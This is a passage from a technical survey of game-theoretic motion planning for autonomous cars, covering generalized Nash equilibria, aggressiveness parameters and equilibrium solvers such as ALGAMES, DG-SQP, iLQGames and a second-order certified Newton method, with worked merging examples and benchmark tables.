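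Solvers search only the narrower set because this makes the calculation easier. Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *Revisiting Generalized Nash Games and Variational Inequalities*, note that variational inequalities are generally far more tractable than quasi-variational ones. For solvers that work directly with the KKT conditions, giving all the cars a single multiplier for each shared constraint removes unknowns. In the merging example, it leaves three equations for three unknowns. According to Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli (2025), in *Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing*, this assumption has become so standard that many papers don't mention it. They add that many numerical solvers converge to normalized solutions even without it.

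### A blocking car that makes way

Pustilnik and Borrelli use a race with three cars to show that the normalized equilibrium can be a strange choice. Car 1 has one lane to itself and starts at 0. Cars 2 and 3 share the other lane, with car 2 at 0.5 and car 3 ahead of it at 0.75. Each car chooses a constant speed $v_i$ for one second, and car 2 may not end ahead of car 3, so $x_2 \le x_3$. The costs are

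$$J_1 = -x_1 + x_2 + \tfrac12 v_1^2, \quad J_2 = -x_2 + x_1 + \tfrac12 v_2^2, \quad J_3 = -x_1 + x_2 + \tfrac12 v_3^2$$

Cars 1 and 2 race each other, and each is penalized for its effort. Car 3 is on car 1's team and can help only by delaying car 2.

Car 1 drives to 1 whatever the others do. Without car 3, car 2 would drive to 1.5. Because car 3 is in the way, the two cars end level at some position $x$. The gradient conditions give car 2 a multiplier of $1.5 - x$ and car 3 a multiplier of $x - 0.75$. Neither can be negative, so there is an equilibrium for every $x$ from 0.75 to 1.5. Below 0.75, car 3 would be reversing and could lower its cost by standing still, so the range of 0.5 to 1.5 printed in the racing paper is too wide.

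The two multipliers are equal at $x = 1.125$. In the normalized equilibrium, the blocking car therefore drives forward and lets its opponent through.

| Final position of cars 2 and 3 | Car 1's cost | Car 2's cost | Car 3's cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.28 | −0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1.125 (normalized) | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.89 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 1.78 |

Pustilnik and Borrelli object that car 3 would have a lower cost if it stayed where it was, but this is true only if car 2 stops behind it. If car 2 plans to end at 1.125, the constraint prevents car 3 from staying at 0.75, so driving forward is its best response. The normalized solution is still an equilibrium, but a planner for car 3 that computes only this solution will never consider blocking, which is also an equilibrium and suits both car 3 and the car it is helping.

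### Aggressiveness as a parameter

To reach other equilibria, Pustilnik and Borrelli fix the ratio between the multipliers in advance. The solver still computes a single multiplier for each shared constraint, but one car's KKT conditions use it as it is and the other's use it multiplied by a positive factor $\alpha$. In the merging example with A first, let B's multiplier be $\alpha$ times A's. Then $8 - t = \alpha(t - 6)$, and

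$$t = \frac{8 + 6\alpha}{1 + \alpha}$$

| $\alpha$ | A ends at | B ends at | A's cost | B's cost | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 11.5 m | 7.5 m | 1.125 | 0.125 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 11 m | 7 m | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 10.5 m | 6.5 m | 0.125 | 1.125 | 1.25 |

As $\alpha$ approaches zero, B gets its target of 8 m and A has to go on to 12 m. As $\alpha$ grows without limit, A gets its target and B drops back to 6 m. Pustilnik and Borrelli observe in a similar two-player example that these extremes are Stackelberg equilibria, the outcomes of a game in which one player moves first and the other responds.

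They interpret $\alpha$ as relative aggressiveness, where a lower value makes the second car more aggressive. The factor changes which equilibrium the planner computes, and so how far it assumes the other car will give way, but leaves both cars' cost functions unchanged. A planner that sets $\alpha = 1/3$ for B assumes that A will end at 11.5 m, and B's position of 7.5 m is safe only if A does.

A single factor for each car is equivalent to Rosen's weights, with $\alpha = r_A / r_B$. The solutions that Pustilnik and Borrelli call non-normalized are therefore normalized equilibria in Rosen's wider sense when one factor applies to all the constraints. Their general method also allows a separate factor for each constraint.

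That extra freedom matters when several constraints are active. Nabetani and colleagues construct a two-player game with two shared constraints that has a continuous range of equilibria. Rosen's weights can reach none of the equilibria in that range and only one outside it. For two cars, a single value of $\alpha$ favours the same car at every time step, so it can't produce equilibria in which A gives way early in the manoeuvre and B gives way later.

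Nabetani and colleagues describe two ways to find the missing equilibria. The price-directed method adds an additional penalty to each car's objective for using up the shared distance, then solves the variational inequality. In the merging example, an additional penalty of 2 for A alone produces the equilibrium at 12 m and 8 m, which no positive finite $\alpha$ reaches exactly because B's multiplier there is zero. A penalty of 4 is too high because A stops at 14 m, leaves a gap of 6 m, and would gain by moving back. The method therefore has to check each solution and discard those in which a car has an additional penalty for an inactive constraint.

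The resource-directed method divides the road instead. B may use the road up to some point $t$, and A may use it from $t + 4$ onwards. If $t$ is between 6 and 8 m, both cars drive up to their limits and the result is an equilibrium. If $t$ is 5 m, B stops there and A drives to its target at 10 m. This is not an equilibrium, because B could still gain by moving forward into the spare metre. *Sufficient conditions to compute any solution of a quasivariational inequality* (Sagratella, 2017) gives more general conditions under which any chosen equilibrium can be found by solving a suitable variational inequality.

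### Aggressiveness in two-car races

Pustilnik and colleagues tested the factor $\alpha$ in simulated races between two identical model cars. Each car's cost function rewards its lead over the other and penalizes acceleration and steering. The cars must stay at least 0.4 m apart, and each plan covers one second in ten steps. The proof that every positive $\alpha$ gives an equilibrium assumes convex problems. The racing problem is nonconvex, so its solutions are only candidate equilibria.

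On a straight track, car 1 started ahead but was slower than car 2. With $\alpha$ near zero, car 2 drove straight and car 1 moved aside, while with a very large $\alpha$, car 1 drove straight and car 2 had to steer around it. The trajectories changed continuously between these extremes, as they do in the merging example with A first.

On a curved track, there were two kinds of solution. Car 2 cut into the corner and forced car 1 wide when $\alpha$ was small, and the roles were reversed when $\alpha$ was large. The solution jumped from one kind to the other near $\alpha = 10$. Car 2 has the inside line in the normalized solution, at $\alpha = 1$, so a planner limited to equal multipliers would never have found the other kind.

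In the merging example, a gradual change in how the cars share the burden can similarly cause a sudden change in passing order. With B first, the ratio $\alpha$ gives $t = (4 + 10\alpha)/(1 + \alpha)$, which lies between 6 and 8 m only if $\alpha$ is between 1/2 and 2. When $\alpha$ exceeds 2, B has to go so far past its target that dropping behind A would lower its cost.

Pustilnik and Borrelli also propose choosing $\alpha$ by an explicit criterion, such as the lowest sum of all the costs, the lowest cost for one player or the highest average speed. The sum was lowest at about $\alpha = 2.5$ on the straight track and close to the jump on the curve. The progress terms cancel in the sum, so minimizing it means choosing the race with the least total acceleration and steering, which is an odd goal for either driver.

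Pustilnik and colleagues tested whether aggression wins races by running 100 simulations on an L-shaped track with random starting positions and speeds. The ego car started 1.5 to 1.75 m behind its opponent, was 0.25 to 0.75 m/s faster at the start, and had a top speed of 3 m/s against 2.85 m/s. It had two seconds to overtake, and both cars solved the game again at every step. The ego car won 43% of the races when both cars used the normalized solution, and 54% when it used $\alpha = 0.05$ and its opponent still used the normalized solution.

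The evidence that a more aggressive strategy raises the chance of winning is weaker than Pustilnik and colleagues claim. With 100 independent races for each setting, the standard error of the difference is about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 11 points could be due to chance. They compared only two values of $\alpha$ and reported no collision rates. The more aggressive ego car also relied on its opponent to respond to its moves, even though the two cars were planning for different equilibria. Pustilnik and colleagues acknowledge that a real racing car would have to estimate its opponent's aggressiveness and adjust to it to avoid crashes.

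### Is the equal split fair?

Equal multipliers mean that a little more room is worth the same to every car. At 12 m and 8 m, moving both cars back would initially lower A's cost by 2 units per metre and barely raise B's. If cars could pay each other for road space, A would buy some from B until they reached 11 m and 7 m. When each car's cost depends only on its own position, as it does here, the normalized equilibrium also has the lowest total cost in its passing order. Pustilnik and Borrelli report a two-player example of this type in which the minimum total cost is not at the normalized solution, but their result comes from an algebra error, and the correct minimum is the normalized solution.

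This argument requires a common scale for the two cars' costs. Multiplying A's cost function by 3 doesn't change how A would drive alone, and the equilibria with A first still have B anywhere from 6 to 8 m. But the condition for equal multipliers becomes $3(t - 6) = 8 - t$, which moves the normalized equilibrium to 10.5 m for A and 6.5 m for B. On the original scale, A's cost falls from 0.5 to 0.125 and B's rises from 0.5 to 1.125.

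The shift is reasonable if A is a loaded lorry that loses three times as much by missing its target, but it is an accident if A's engineers just chose larger numbers when they tuned the cost function. A manufacturer could also exploit the effect by overstating its cars' costs to other planners. In the original example, equal multipliers give each car a cost of 0.5 because both cars have the same cost per squared metre. Equal multipliers don't generally produce equal costs.

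Traffic rules often deliberately divide the burden unequally. A driver joining a main road usually has to give way to those already on it, regardless of how much each would gain from more room. Prignoli, Borrelli and colleagues use such rules in a racing planner in *Regulation-Aware Game-Theoretic Motion Planning for Autonomous Racing*. The rules limit what the defending car may do, and the attacking car accounts for those limits when planning to overtake. In simulation, their planner overtook more effectively than planners that ignored the rules or assumed that the opponent would not react.

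The equal split is more useful as a convention than as a standard of fairness. Two planners that have both cost functions and use the same passing order will compute the same plan if both use equal multipliers and the normalized equilibrium is unique. A rule that always gave A its target would coordinate the cars just as well if both planners followed it.

### Finding several passing orders

A solver that improves a trajectory in small steps either keeps the passing order of its starting guess or ends up in whichever order the early steps lead to. In many planners, the starting guess therefore decides which vehicle goes first, even if no engineer intended it to. Other planners fix a passing order before they solve the game.

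Bhatt, Askari and colleagues (2024), in *MultiNash-PF*, present an algorithm that looks for equilibria in several passing orders at once. Each agent's cost depends only on its own trajectory, as in the merging example, so the algorithm can find local equilibria by searching for local minima of the total cost. These equilibria have equal multipliers, so in the merging example the method would look for A at 11 m with B at 7 m and A at 7 m with B at 11 m, but not for the other ways to split the burden within each order.

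The search uses a particle filter, which engineers normally use to track an object from noisy measurements by following many guesses in parallel. Bhatt and colleagues give the filter artificial measurements that make a joint trajectory more probable the closer it stays to the agents' preferred paths and the better it satisfies the constraints. The peaks of this probability correspond to the low points of the total cost. The filter builds 50 complete joint trajectories step by step, and an algorithm groups the similar ones. The average of each group becomes the starting guess for an ordinary optimization solver, which computes the precise equilibrium.

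For two agents driving towards each other, the method found two equilibria: both move to their right, or both move to their left. In a harder test, the agents had to swap places around an obstacle with a radius of 4 m while staying 3 m apart, and the method found six equilibria. In two of them, the agents pass on opposite sides of the obstacle. In the other four, both use the same side, and one waits for the other.

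Bhatt and colleagues compared this with restarting the solver from random guesses until it had found all six. Over 100 repetitions, random restarts needed 18.64 solver runs on average, while their method always needed 6. The average time fell from 6.71 to 3.36 seconds, including 0.37 seconds for the particle filter. Much of the difference arises because random restarts often find an equilibrium they have already found. Even if each restart were equally likely to find any of the six, finding them all would take 14.7 runs on average.

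The comparison assumes that the number of equilibria is known, because the random search would otherwise have no rule for when to stop. Bhatt and colleagues note that their particle filter may not find every equilibrium. The six-equilibrium calculation also takes more than three seconds, which is far too slow to repeat ten times a second.

In an experiment with a small wheeled robot and a person swapping places, Bhatt and colleagues computed the two equilibria in advance. The robot compared the person's path so far with the person's path in each equilibrium. Once one was clearly closer, the robot followed its own part of that equilibrium. It reached its goal without a collision in all ten trials. The person was told to pass on a randomly chosen side, so the trials didn't include anyone who hesitated, changed sides or waited for the robot to decide.

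## How do solvers find an equilibrium?

A car that replans ten times a second has at most 100 milliseconds to compute an equilibrium for itself and the cars around it. A solver can let the cars improve their plans in turn until none has a reason to change, or it can solve all the cars' KKT conditions as one system. Either way, it usually finds only a local equilibrium, and the starting guess affects which one it finds. Most published solve times date from 2019 to 2024. They are useful for comparing the methods, but a current computer would be faster.

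### Iterated best response

Iterated best response starts with a guess for every car's plan. The solver computes the best plan for one car while holding the others fixed, then moves to the next car. It stops when a full round changes no plan. If each car then has the best of all the plans available to it, the result is a GNE by definition. Each step is an ordinary planning problem for one car, so engineers can reuse existing planners.

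Suppose A and B in the merging example both start at their targets, 10 m and 8 m. If A updates first, it moves to 12 m, and B stays at its 8 m target. If B updates first, it drops back to 6 m, and A stays at its 10 m target. The car that updates first therefore makes all the room, although the cost functions don't require it to.

The solver can also update both cars at the same time, which allows parallel computation. From the same start, A moves to 12 m and B to 6 m, because each makes room for the other. The gap is now 6 m, so both return to their targets in the next round, and the solver alternates between these two pairs forever. Moving each car only halfway to its best response prevents this cycle and gives 11 m and 7 m after one round.

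Smaller steps don't help if no equilibrium exists. For example, in the racing game with a broken-down car in the middle of the track, the updates never end.

Le Cleac'h, Schwager and Manchester (2021), in *ALGAMES*, point out that the method is guaranteed to converge only under very restrictive conditions. The work in each round grows linearly with the number of players, but the number of rounds is hard to predict. They found that their own solver, ALGAMES, was 4 to 10 times faster than the method on a game that kept players apart with a penalty for coming close rather than a hard constraint.

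### Newton's method for all the cars at once

Newton's method solves a system of equations by replacing it with a linear approximation at the current guess, solving the approximation, and repeating from the new point. In a vehicle game, the unknowns are all the cars' plans and multipliers. The equations are every car's gradient condition, the vehicle models and the active constraints. The residual measures how far the current guess is from satisfying these equations.

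With A first and a single multiplier $\lambda$ for the distance constraint, the merging example has three equations:

$$x_A - 10 - \lambda = 0, \qquad x_B - 8 + \lambda = 0, \qquad x_A - x_B - 4 = 0$$

If both cars start at their targets with $\lambda = 0$, the first two equations hold and the third is off by 2 m. One Newton step gives $\lambda = 1$, with A at 11 m and B at 7 m. One step is enough because the equations are linear. Steering and curved roads make them nonlinear, so the solver then needs several steps.

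If each car has its own multiplier, the equilibria form a continuous range, and the Newton step is no longer unique. Le Cleac'h and colleagues studied a game with three cars and 17 active collision constraints, which left 17 free directions. They moved the solution along these directions and found that two accounted for most of the variation in the trajectories. Moving along either of these two benefited one car at the expense of the others.

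Newton's method roughly doubles the number of correct digits at every step when it is close to a well-behaved solution, but further away a full step can make the guess worse. A solver for a single car can shorten the step until the cost falls, but in a game the same step may lower A's cost and raise B's. Most game solvers therefore check whether the residual falls instead. A zero residual shows only that the first-order conditions hold, so the result may still be a saddle point, as with the car waiting directly behind a stopped one.

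Newton's method also needs equations, but a minimum distance is an inequality. If B's target were 4 m instead of 8 m, both cars could reach their targets, but a solver that treated the distance constraint as active would pull them together to 9 m and 5 m, with $\lambda = -1$. The negative multiplier shows that the solver should drop the constraint. With hundreds of constraints, finding the right active set by trial and error can take a long time, and the main solvers differ mostly in how they handle this. All of them use derivatives, unlike the particle swarm search in some merging planners.

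### Penalties and prices in ALGAMES

ALGAMES uses an augmented Lagrangian, which combines a multiplier with a penalty. Let $c = 4 - (x_A - x_B)$ be the amount by which the cars are too close. Each car's cost gains the terms $\lambda c + \tfrac12 \rho c^2$, where $\rho$ is the penalty weight. The solver finds a point where every car's gradient is zero, using Newton's method, and then updates the multiplier and raises the weight:

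$$\lambda \leftarrow \max(0,\; \lambda + \rho c), \qquad \rho \leftarrow 10\rho$$

The quadratic penalty applies only if the cars are too close or the multiplier is positive. The table shows the merging example with a starting weight of 1 that increases tenfold each round, the settings Le Cleac'h and colleagues used throughout.

| Round | Penalty weight | Multiplier at the start | Gap found | Shortfall |
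|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 3.33 m | 67 cm |
| 2 | 10 | 0.667 | 3.97 m | 3.2 cm |
| 3 | 100 | 0.984 | 3.9998 m | 0.16 mm |

Without a multiplier, a penalty with a weight of 100 would leave the cars 1 cm too close. Matching the third round would take a weight of more than 6,000, and weights that large make the equations sensitive to numerical errors. The multiplier lets the solver use moderate weights instead.

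ALGAMES returns a normalized equilibrium if it converges. Both cars' multipliers start at zero and are updated the same way, so they stay equal.

Le Cleac'h and colleagues tested the solver on 1,000 variations of a three-car merge. It converged in 99.5% of them and took 110 ms on average. The failures typically began with a poor starting guess. In that guess, no car steers, brakes or accelerates, so a fast car may drive straight through the one in front. The solver then has to separate the two trajectories, but the detour this requires incurs a penalty because the road edges are close, and the solver gets stuck with the cars overlapping.

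### Complementarity solvers

The KKT conditions require either the multiplier or the slack of each inequality to be zero. Systems of this kind can be written as a mixed complementarity problem, in which each unknown has a lower and an upper bound and is paired with an equation that must hold unless the unknown is at a bound. Multipliers have a lower bound of zero, while positions and inputs have no bounds.

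The usual solver for these problems is PATH, which dates from the 1990s. *Context-Triggered Contingency Games for Strategic Multi-Agent Interaction* (2025) calls it the de facto standard but notes that it was not designed for real-time use. Fridovich-Keil (2026) writes in *MixedComplementarityProblems.jl* that PATH is closed-source and solves only one problem at a time. He presents an open-source alternative using an interior-point method.

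An interior-point method relaxes the condition that either the slack $w$ or the multiplier $\lambda$ of each constraint must be zero. It first requires $w\lambda = \tau$ for some positive $\tau$, then reduces $\tau$ towards zero. In the merging example, $\tau = 1$ gives a gap of 4.73 m, $\tau = 0.1$ gives 4.10 m and $\tau = 0.01$ gives 4.01 m. In these intermediate solutions the vehicles keep more than the required distance, whereas in those of the augmented Lagrangian they keep slightly less. The solver does not need to identify the active constraints in advance, because each constraint's slack or multiplier goes to zero as $\tau$ falls.

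Fridovich-Keil's solver can also solve a batch of games in parallel if they have the same structure, such as lane changes with different starting positions. For two-car lane changes, this was about 100 times faster than calling PATH once for each game. The speed-up comes largely from parallel processing, so a planner that needs only one solution would gain much less. Solving in batches is useful for contingency planning, where the car has to consider several scenarios, and could also be used to try several starting guesses at once. The solver gives all players the same multiplier on each shared constraint, so it too looks for normalized equilibria.

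*NashOpt* (2025), a Python library, can find all the equilibria of a game with quadratic costs and linear constraints by mixed-integer programming, which is optimization that includes yes-or-no variables. Steering and distances in the plane are nonlinear, so most vehicle games need the library's other method, nonlinear least squares, which is not guaranteed to find every equilibrium.

### Sequential quadratic programming in DG-SQP

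*A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (Zhu and Borrelli, 2022) introduced a solver called DG-SQP. At each iteration, it linearizes the constraints and solves one convex quadratic program for all the cars together. The program keeps the inequality constraints as inequalities, so its solution determines which of them are active. Like ALGAMES, DG-SQP uses equal multipliers.

A quadratic program needs a symmetric matrix of second derivatives. In a game, each row of this matrix comes from a different player's cost, so the matrix is often asymmetric. DG-SQP averages the matrix with its transpose and removes any negative curvature. If the matrix was already symmetric and positive definite, the step is the same as Newton's. The matrix can meet both conditions in potential games, where minimizing a single function yields an equilibrium.

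Averaging does the most damage when the cars have opposite goals. In the small racing game, the leader minimizes $-y_1 y_2$ and the follower minimizes $y_1 y_2$. The matrix and its average are

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \quad\text{and}\quad \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

so the approximation loses the entire interaction between the two cars. Real racing costs also include effort and progress, which leave something in the matrix. Zhu and Borrelli prove that DG-SQP converges linearly if it starts close enough to a regular local equilibrium with a good enough approximation of the matrix. Linear convergence means that the error shrinks by a roughly constant factor at each step, which is slower than Newton's method.

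Zhu and Borrelli first repeated the three-car merge from the ALGAMES tests. DG-SQP converged in 99.3% of 1,000 trials and took 0.46 seconds on average. They then compared DG-SQP with ALGAMES in two-car races around a bend, with 200 random starts for each combination of bend and horizon. Each step lasted 0.1 seconds, so a 25-step horizon covers 2.5 seconds.

| Bend | Steps | DG-SQP solved | ALGAMES solved | DG-SQP's mean time |
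|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45° | 10 | 200 | 200 | 0.02 s |
| 45° | 25 | 185 | 172 | 0.49 s |
| 75° | 25 | 169 | 136 | 0.89 s |
| 90° | 10 | 200 | 198 | 0.03 s |
| 90° | 20 | 193 | 167 | 0.41 s |
| 90° | 25 | 172 | 142 | 0.47 s |

In 1,000 games of 15 steps on a full racetrack, DG-SQP solved 814 and ALGAMES solved 618. In the bends, about two thirds of ALGAMES's failures came from diverging iterations. DG-SQP more often oscillated until it reached its limit of 50 iterations, and most of its plans at that point still satisfied the constraints. A car could follow such a plan in an emergency, although it is not an equilibrium.

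These results are now dated, and the comparison was slightly uneven because Zhu and Borrelli wrote their own Python version of ALGAMES and reported no solve times for it. The original ALGAMES, written in the compiled language Julia, was about four times faster than DG-SQP on the merge.

A longer paper on racing, also called *A Sequential Quadratic Programming Approach* (Zhu and Borrelli, 2024), examines which parts of the DG-SQP solver matter. The full version solved 94 of 100 games. It solved only 35 without a rule that lets it take several full steps even if they increase the residual, and return to an earlier point if those steps fail. DG-SQP also adds a constant to the diagonal of the matrix to keep the early steps short, and reduces the constant over time. It solved no games when this constant was left out.

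The choice of coordinates had an even larger effect. Racing planners often describe a car's position by its distance along the track and its offset from the centre line. This makes progress and track limits easy to express, but the equations break down at a bend's centre of curvature. Zhu and Borrelli switched to ordinary map coordinates and added an approximate progress variable. With 25 steps on an L-shaped track, DG-SQP's success rate rose from about 1% to more than 85%, roughly six times PATH's rate on the same approximate game.

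One test used a full-size car and a dynamic bicycle model at a hairpin on the Formula 1 track in Austin. DG-SQP solved 77 of 100 games with 25 steps, more than three times as many as PATH. Some solutions took up to two minutes, so the solver is useful for offline study but far too slow to control a moving car.

### Repeated linear-quadratic games

The solvers described so far compute open-loop plans, though engineers can also apply iterated best response to feedback rules. Fridovich-Keil, Ratner and colleagues developed a feedback-strategy solver, which later papers call iLQGames, in *Efficient Iterative Linear-Quadratic Approximations for Nonlinear Multi-Player General-Sum Differential Games* (2019). It uses the fact that games with linear vehicle models and quadratic costs are easy to solve.

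The solver simulates the cars under their current strategies and approximates the game around the resulting trajectory. It then solves the approximate game backwards from the last time step. At each step, the solver has already computed how every car will respond later, so it only has to solve a set of linear equations for the present inputs. This gives each car a rule that corrects its input in proportion to how far all the cars deviate from the trajectory. The solver moves a small fraction of the way towards the new rules, often 1%, and repeats the process. With full steps it often diverged, because the new trajectory was too far from the one used for the approximation.

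In a simulated intersection with two cars and a pedestrian, each iteration took less than 8 ms and the whole solution took less than 0.25 seconds. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues do not guarantee that the iterations converge. Even if they do, the result is an equilibrium of the last approximation and may not be a local equilibrium of the original game. This is because the approximation leaves out some of the ways one player's actions affect another's costs.

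The standard version also has no hard constraints. Instead, it penalizes cars for being close together, and the engineer has to choose the penalty's weight. Le Cleac'h and colleagues used a weight of 100 for merging, but had to raise it to 1,000 for some of the intersection games because the cars otherwise stayed too close. The higher weight slowed the solver. Their average solve times from 2021 are as follows:

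| Scenario | Players | ALGAMES | iLQGames |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 2 | 38 ms | 104 ms |
| Merging | 3 | 89 ms | 197 ms |
| Merging | 4 | 860 ms | 705 ms |
| Intersection | 2 | 50 ms | 752 ms |
| Intersection | 3 | 116 ms | 362 ms |
| Intersection | 4 | 509 ms | 1,905 ms |

ALGAMES was faster in every case except the four-car merge. But the two solvers solve different problems, since ALGAMES returns fixed plans and the other returns rules for reacting.

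### Feedback equilibria with hard constraints

In *The Computation of Approximate Generalized Feedback Nash Equilibria*, Laine, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2021) set out to combine feedback strategies with hard constraints. An exact solution quickly becomes impractical as the plan gets longer. Choosing a car's current input requires the derivatives of the other cars' later strategies, which describe how their inputs will change with the state. Those derivatives depend on second derivatives of the strategies one step later, which depend on third derivatives of the strategies after that, and so on. A plan with 100 steps would require derivatives of about the hundredth order.

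Laine and colleagues keep the first derivatives of the later rules and set the higher derivatives to zero. They call the result a generalized feedback quasi-Nash equilibrium. With convex costs and linear constraints, it is an exact feedback equilibrium. Otherwise, errors accumulate from the end of the plan back to the beginning, and Laine and colleagues warn that the approximate trajectory may differ considerably from the true one.

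Their algorithm solves a series of constrained linear-quadratic games. Within each game, it starts with a set of constraints it treats as active, adds any that block the next step, and drops those with negative multipliers. In a convex problem with a single car, dropping such a constraint lets the plan move away from the limit, but in a game the plan may move straight back to it, causing the solver to cycle. This happened in two of the four main iterations of their example, a lane change with three cars and 100 time steps. The algorithm accepted the unfinished result each time, continued, and converged after 5.14 seconds, most of it spent evaluating functions and derivatives. It is not guaranteed to converge in general.

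### Testing for a true local equilibrium

Zhang and Tsiotras returned to open-loop plans in September 2026 with a Newton solver that checks the second-order condition and tries to steer away from solutions that fail it. For each car, the solver builds the matrix

$$K^i = \begin{pmatrix} H^i & (A^i)^\top \\ A^i & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

where $H^i$ contains the second derivatives of the car's Lagrangian with respect to its own variables, and $A^i$ contains the gradients of its vehicle model and active constraints. The inertia of a matrix is its number of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues. If the car has $d$ variables and $t$ independent constraints, each constraint accounts for one positive and one negative eigenvalue. The remaining $d - t$ directions are those in which the car can still move, and the cost must curve upwards in all of them. The car therefore passes the test if $K^i$ has exactly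 $d$ positive and $t$ negative eigenvalues.

The solver can factor the matrix into a product of simpler matrices, as it would to solve linear equations, and count the signs on the diagonal of the middle factor without computing the eigenvalues.

For the car that waits 4 m directly behind a stopped one, there are two position variables and one active constraint:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} -2.5 & 0 & 8 \\ 0 & -2.5 & 0 \\ 8 & 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

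This matrix has one positive and two negative eigenvalues instead of two positive and one negative, so the plan fails.

If a car fails the check during the search, the solver adds $\epsilon$ to the diagonal of $H^i$. It uses bisection to find the smallest value that passes, to within a tolerance. In the example, $\epsilon$ must exceed 2.5. Suppose the waiting car is 1 cm to the side of the line through both cars. An ordinary Newton step takes it back to the line, because Newton's method steps toward any point where the gradient is zero. With $\epsilon = 3$, the step has the opposite sign and moves the car out to about 6 cm, where it can begin to drive around the obstacle.

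A common alternative is to multiply $\epsilon$ by ten until the test succeeds. Starting from 0.01, $\epsilon$ would reach 10, and the car would move out to only 1.3 cm. Zhang and Tsiotras found that their more precise search generally needed fewer iterations, especially in games with six or seven cars.

The complete method, slightly simplified, is:

```
start with a guess y for all plans and multipliers
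repeat
    find the constraints that are active at y
    for each car i
        add a cost that keeps it away from its inactive constraints
        build K_i and count its positive and negative eigenvalues
        if the counts are right, set eps_i = 0
        otherwise find the smallest eps_i that makes them right
    build the joint matrix D from all the cars' equations,
        adding eps_i to the diagonal of H_i
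    solve D * step = -residual(y)
    y = y + step
until the residual is small enough
for each car i
    repeat the test on K_i with eps_i = 0
return y, certified if every car passes
```

The last test matters because the correction can fail. If the waiting car starts exactly on the line, its sideways gradient is zero and no value of $\epsilon$ moves it. The solver then returns the saddle point but does not certify it.

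Zhang and Tsiotras prove that the correction makes saddle points of this type unstable if the cars influence each other weakly enough. Cars negotiating the same gap influence each other strongly, so the theorem is least useful in the hardest cases. They also prove fast convergence near a regular equilibrium, assuming the joint matrix is invertible. If two cars have separate multipliers for the same active distance constraint, the system contains the same equation twice, so the matrix is not invertible and the convergence theorem doesn't apply.

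### The merging and intersection benchmarks

Zhang and Tsiotras ran 100 trials with random starting states for each number of cars from two to eight. In the merging game, the cars start in two lanes, and each car's objective is to end up in the left one. In the intersection game, the cars approach a four-way crossing without signals, and each car's objective is to keep its lane and speed.

Without the correction, the solver often returned solutions that failed the second-order test, particularly with many cars. The correction considerably raised the share of certified solutions, but a single starting guess still did not always produce one in the larger merging games. Zhang and Tsiotras then tried up to ten random starting guesses and kept the first certified solution. This succeeded in 100% of cases with two to seven cars and 98% with eight.

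The restarts show that certified solutions usually exist and that the main difficulty is starting near one. Running the restarts one after another can take up to ten times as long as a single attempt. Even a certified solution is only a local equilibrium, so a car might still gain by switching the passing order.

The new solver was faster than ALGAMES and iLQGames for every number of cars in both games, with or without the correction. All the solvers ran on a single processor thread and stopped at the same residual, but iLQGames again used soft penalties for collisions. The correction added a modest amount of time in the merging game and almost none at the intersection.

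The solver also planned for four miniature race cars on a real track, looking 20 steps ahead. It typically finished a plan in less than 130 ms (about eight plans per second), while a separate controller on each car followed the latest plan at 100 updates per second. Solve times can vary widely, however. When Le Cleac'h and colleagues ran ALGAMES in a receding-horizon loop for a three-car merge, an update took 14 ms on average with a standard deviation of 72 ms, so some updates must have taken far longer than the average.

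### Why each additional car costs more than the last

In these benchmarks, each car has 120 variables (four states and two inputs at each of 20 steps) and 80 equations for its vehicle model. The total numbers of variables and equations grow in proportion to the number of cars, but the number of distance constraints grows with the number of pairs. Two circles represent each car, so each pair has four distances to check at every step, or 80 constraints over the 20 steps.

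| Cars | Pairs | Variables | Vehicle-model equations | Distance constraints | All constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 240 | 160 | 80 | 240 |
| 4 | 6 | 480 | 320 | 480 | 800 |
| 6 | 15 | 720 | 480 | 1,200 | 1,680 |
| 8 | 28 | 960 | 640 | 2,240 | 2,880 |

Going from two cars to eight multiplies the number of variables by 4 and the number of distance constraints by 28. With 20 cars there would be 15,200 distance constraints.

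Most of these constraints are inactive at any moment, meaning they are not at their limits, and the solver includes only the active ones in its linear equations. The active ones add computation because they link cars that would otherwise be separate. A single car's equations connect each time step only to the next, so most entries of the matrix are zero and the solver can skip them. When the solver eliminates a variable that appears in two linked cars' equations, it creates new non-zero entries between the other variables in those equations. In dense traffic, these entries can fill much of the matrix. Solving a completely full matrix with four times as many unknowns takes 64 times as much computation.

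Le Cleac'h and colleagues estimate that the work per ALGAMES iteration grows with the cube of the number of players, and *An Iterative Quadratic Method for General-Sum Differential Games with Feedback Linearizable Dynamics* (2019) gives the same rule for iterative linear-quadratic solvers. For both methods, the work per iteration grows only linearly with the length of the horizon. Harder games may also need more iterations. ALGAMES took about 23 times as long to solve a merging problem with four cars as one with two, whereas cubic growth alone would give a factor of 8.

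Zhang and Tsiotras conclude that using a single solver for all the vehicles is practical only when there is a moderate number of them and they interact strongly. For large groups, they suggest including only nearby vehicles in each game, dividing the computation among several solvers, or organizing the vehicles in a hierarchy.

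## When do cooperative, selfish and competitive cars have the same equilibria?

In the merging example, each car's cost has so far depended only on its own position. An engineer could make the cars competitive by adding the rival's position to each cost, so that every metre the rival gains costs one unit. Subtracting the rival's position would make them cooperative. The costs become

$$J_A = \tfrac12 (x_A - 10)^2 + w\,x_B, \qquad J_B = \tfrac12 (x_B - 8)^2 + w\,x_A$$

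where the weight $w$ is 1 for competitive cars, 0 for selfish cars and −1 for cooperative cars. The table shows A's cost when B ends at 7 m. A's nearest permitted positions are then 11 m, ahead of B, and 3 m, behind it.

| Objective | $w$ | A at 11 m | A at 12 m | A at 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive | 1 | 7.5 | 9 | 31.5 |
| Selfish | 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 24.5 |
| Cooperative | −1 | −6.5 | −5 | 17.5 |

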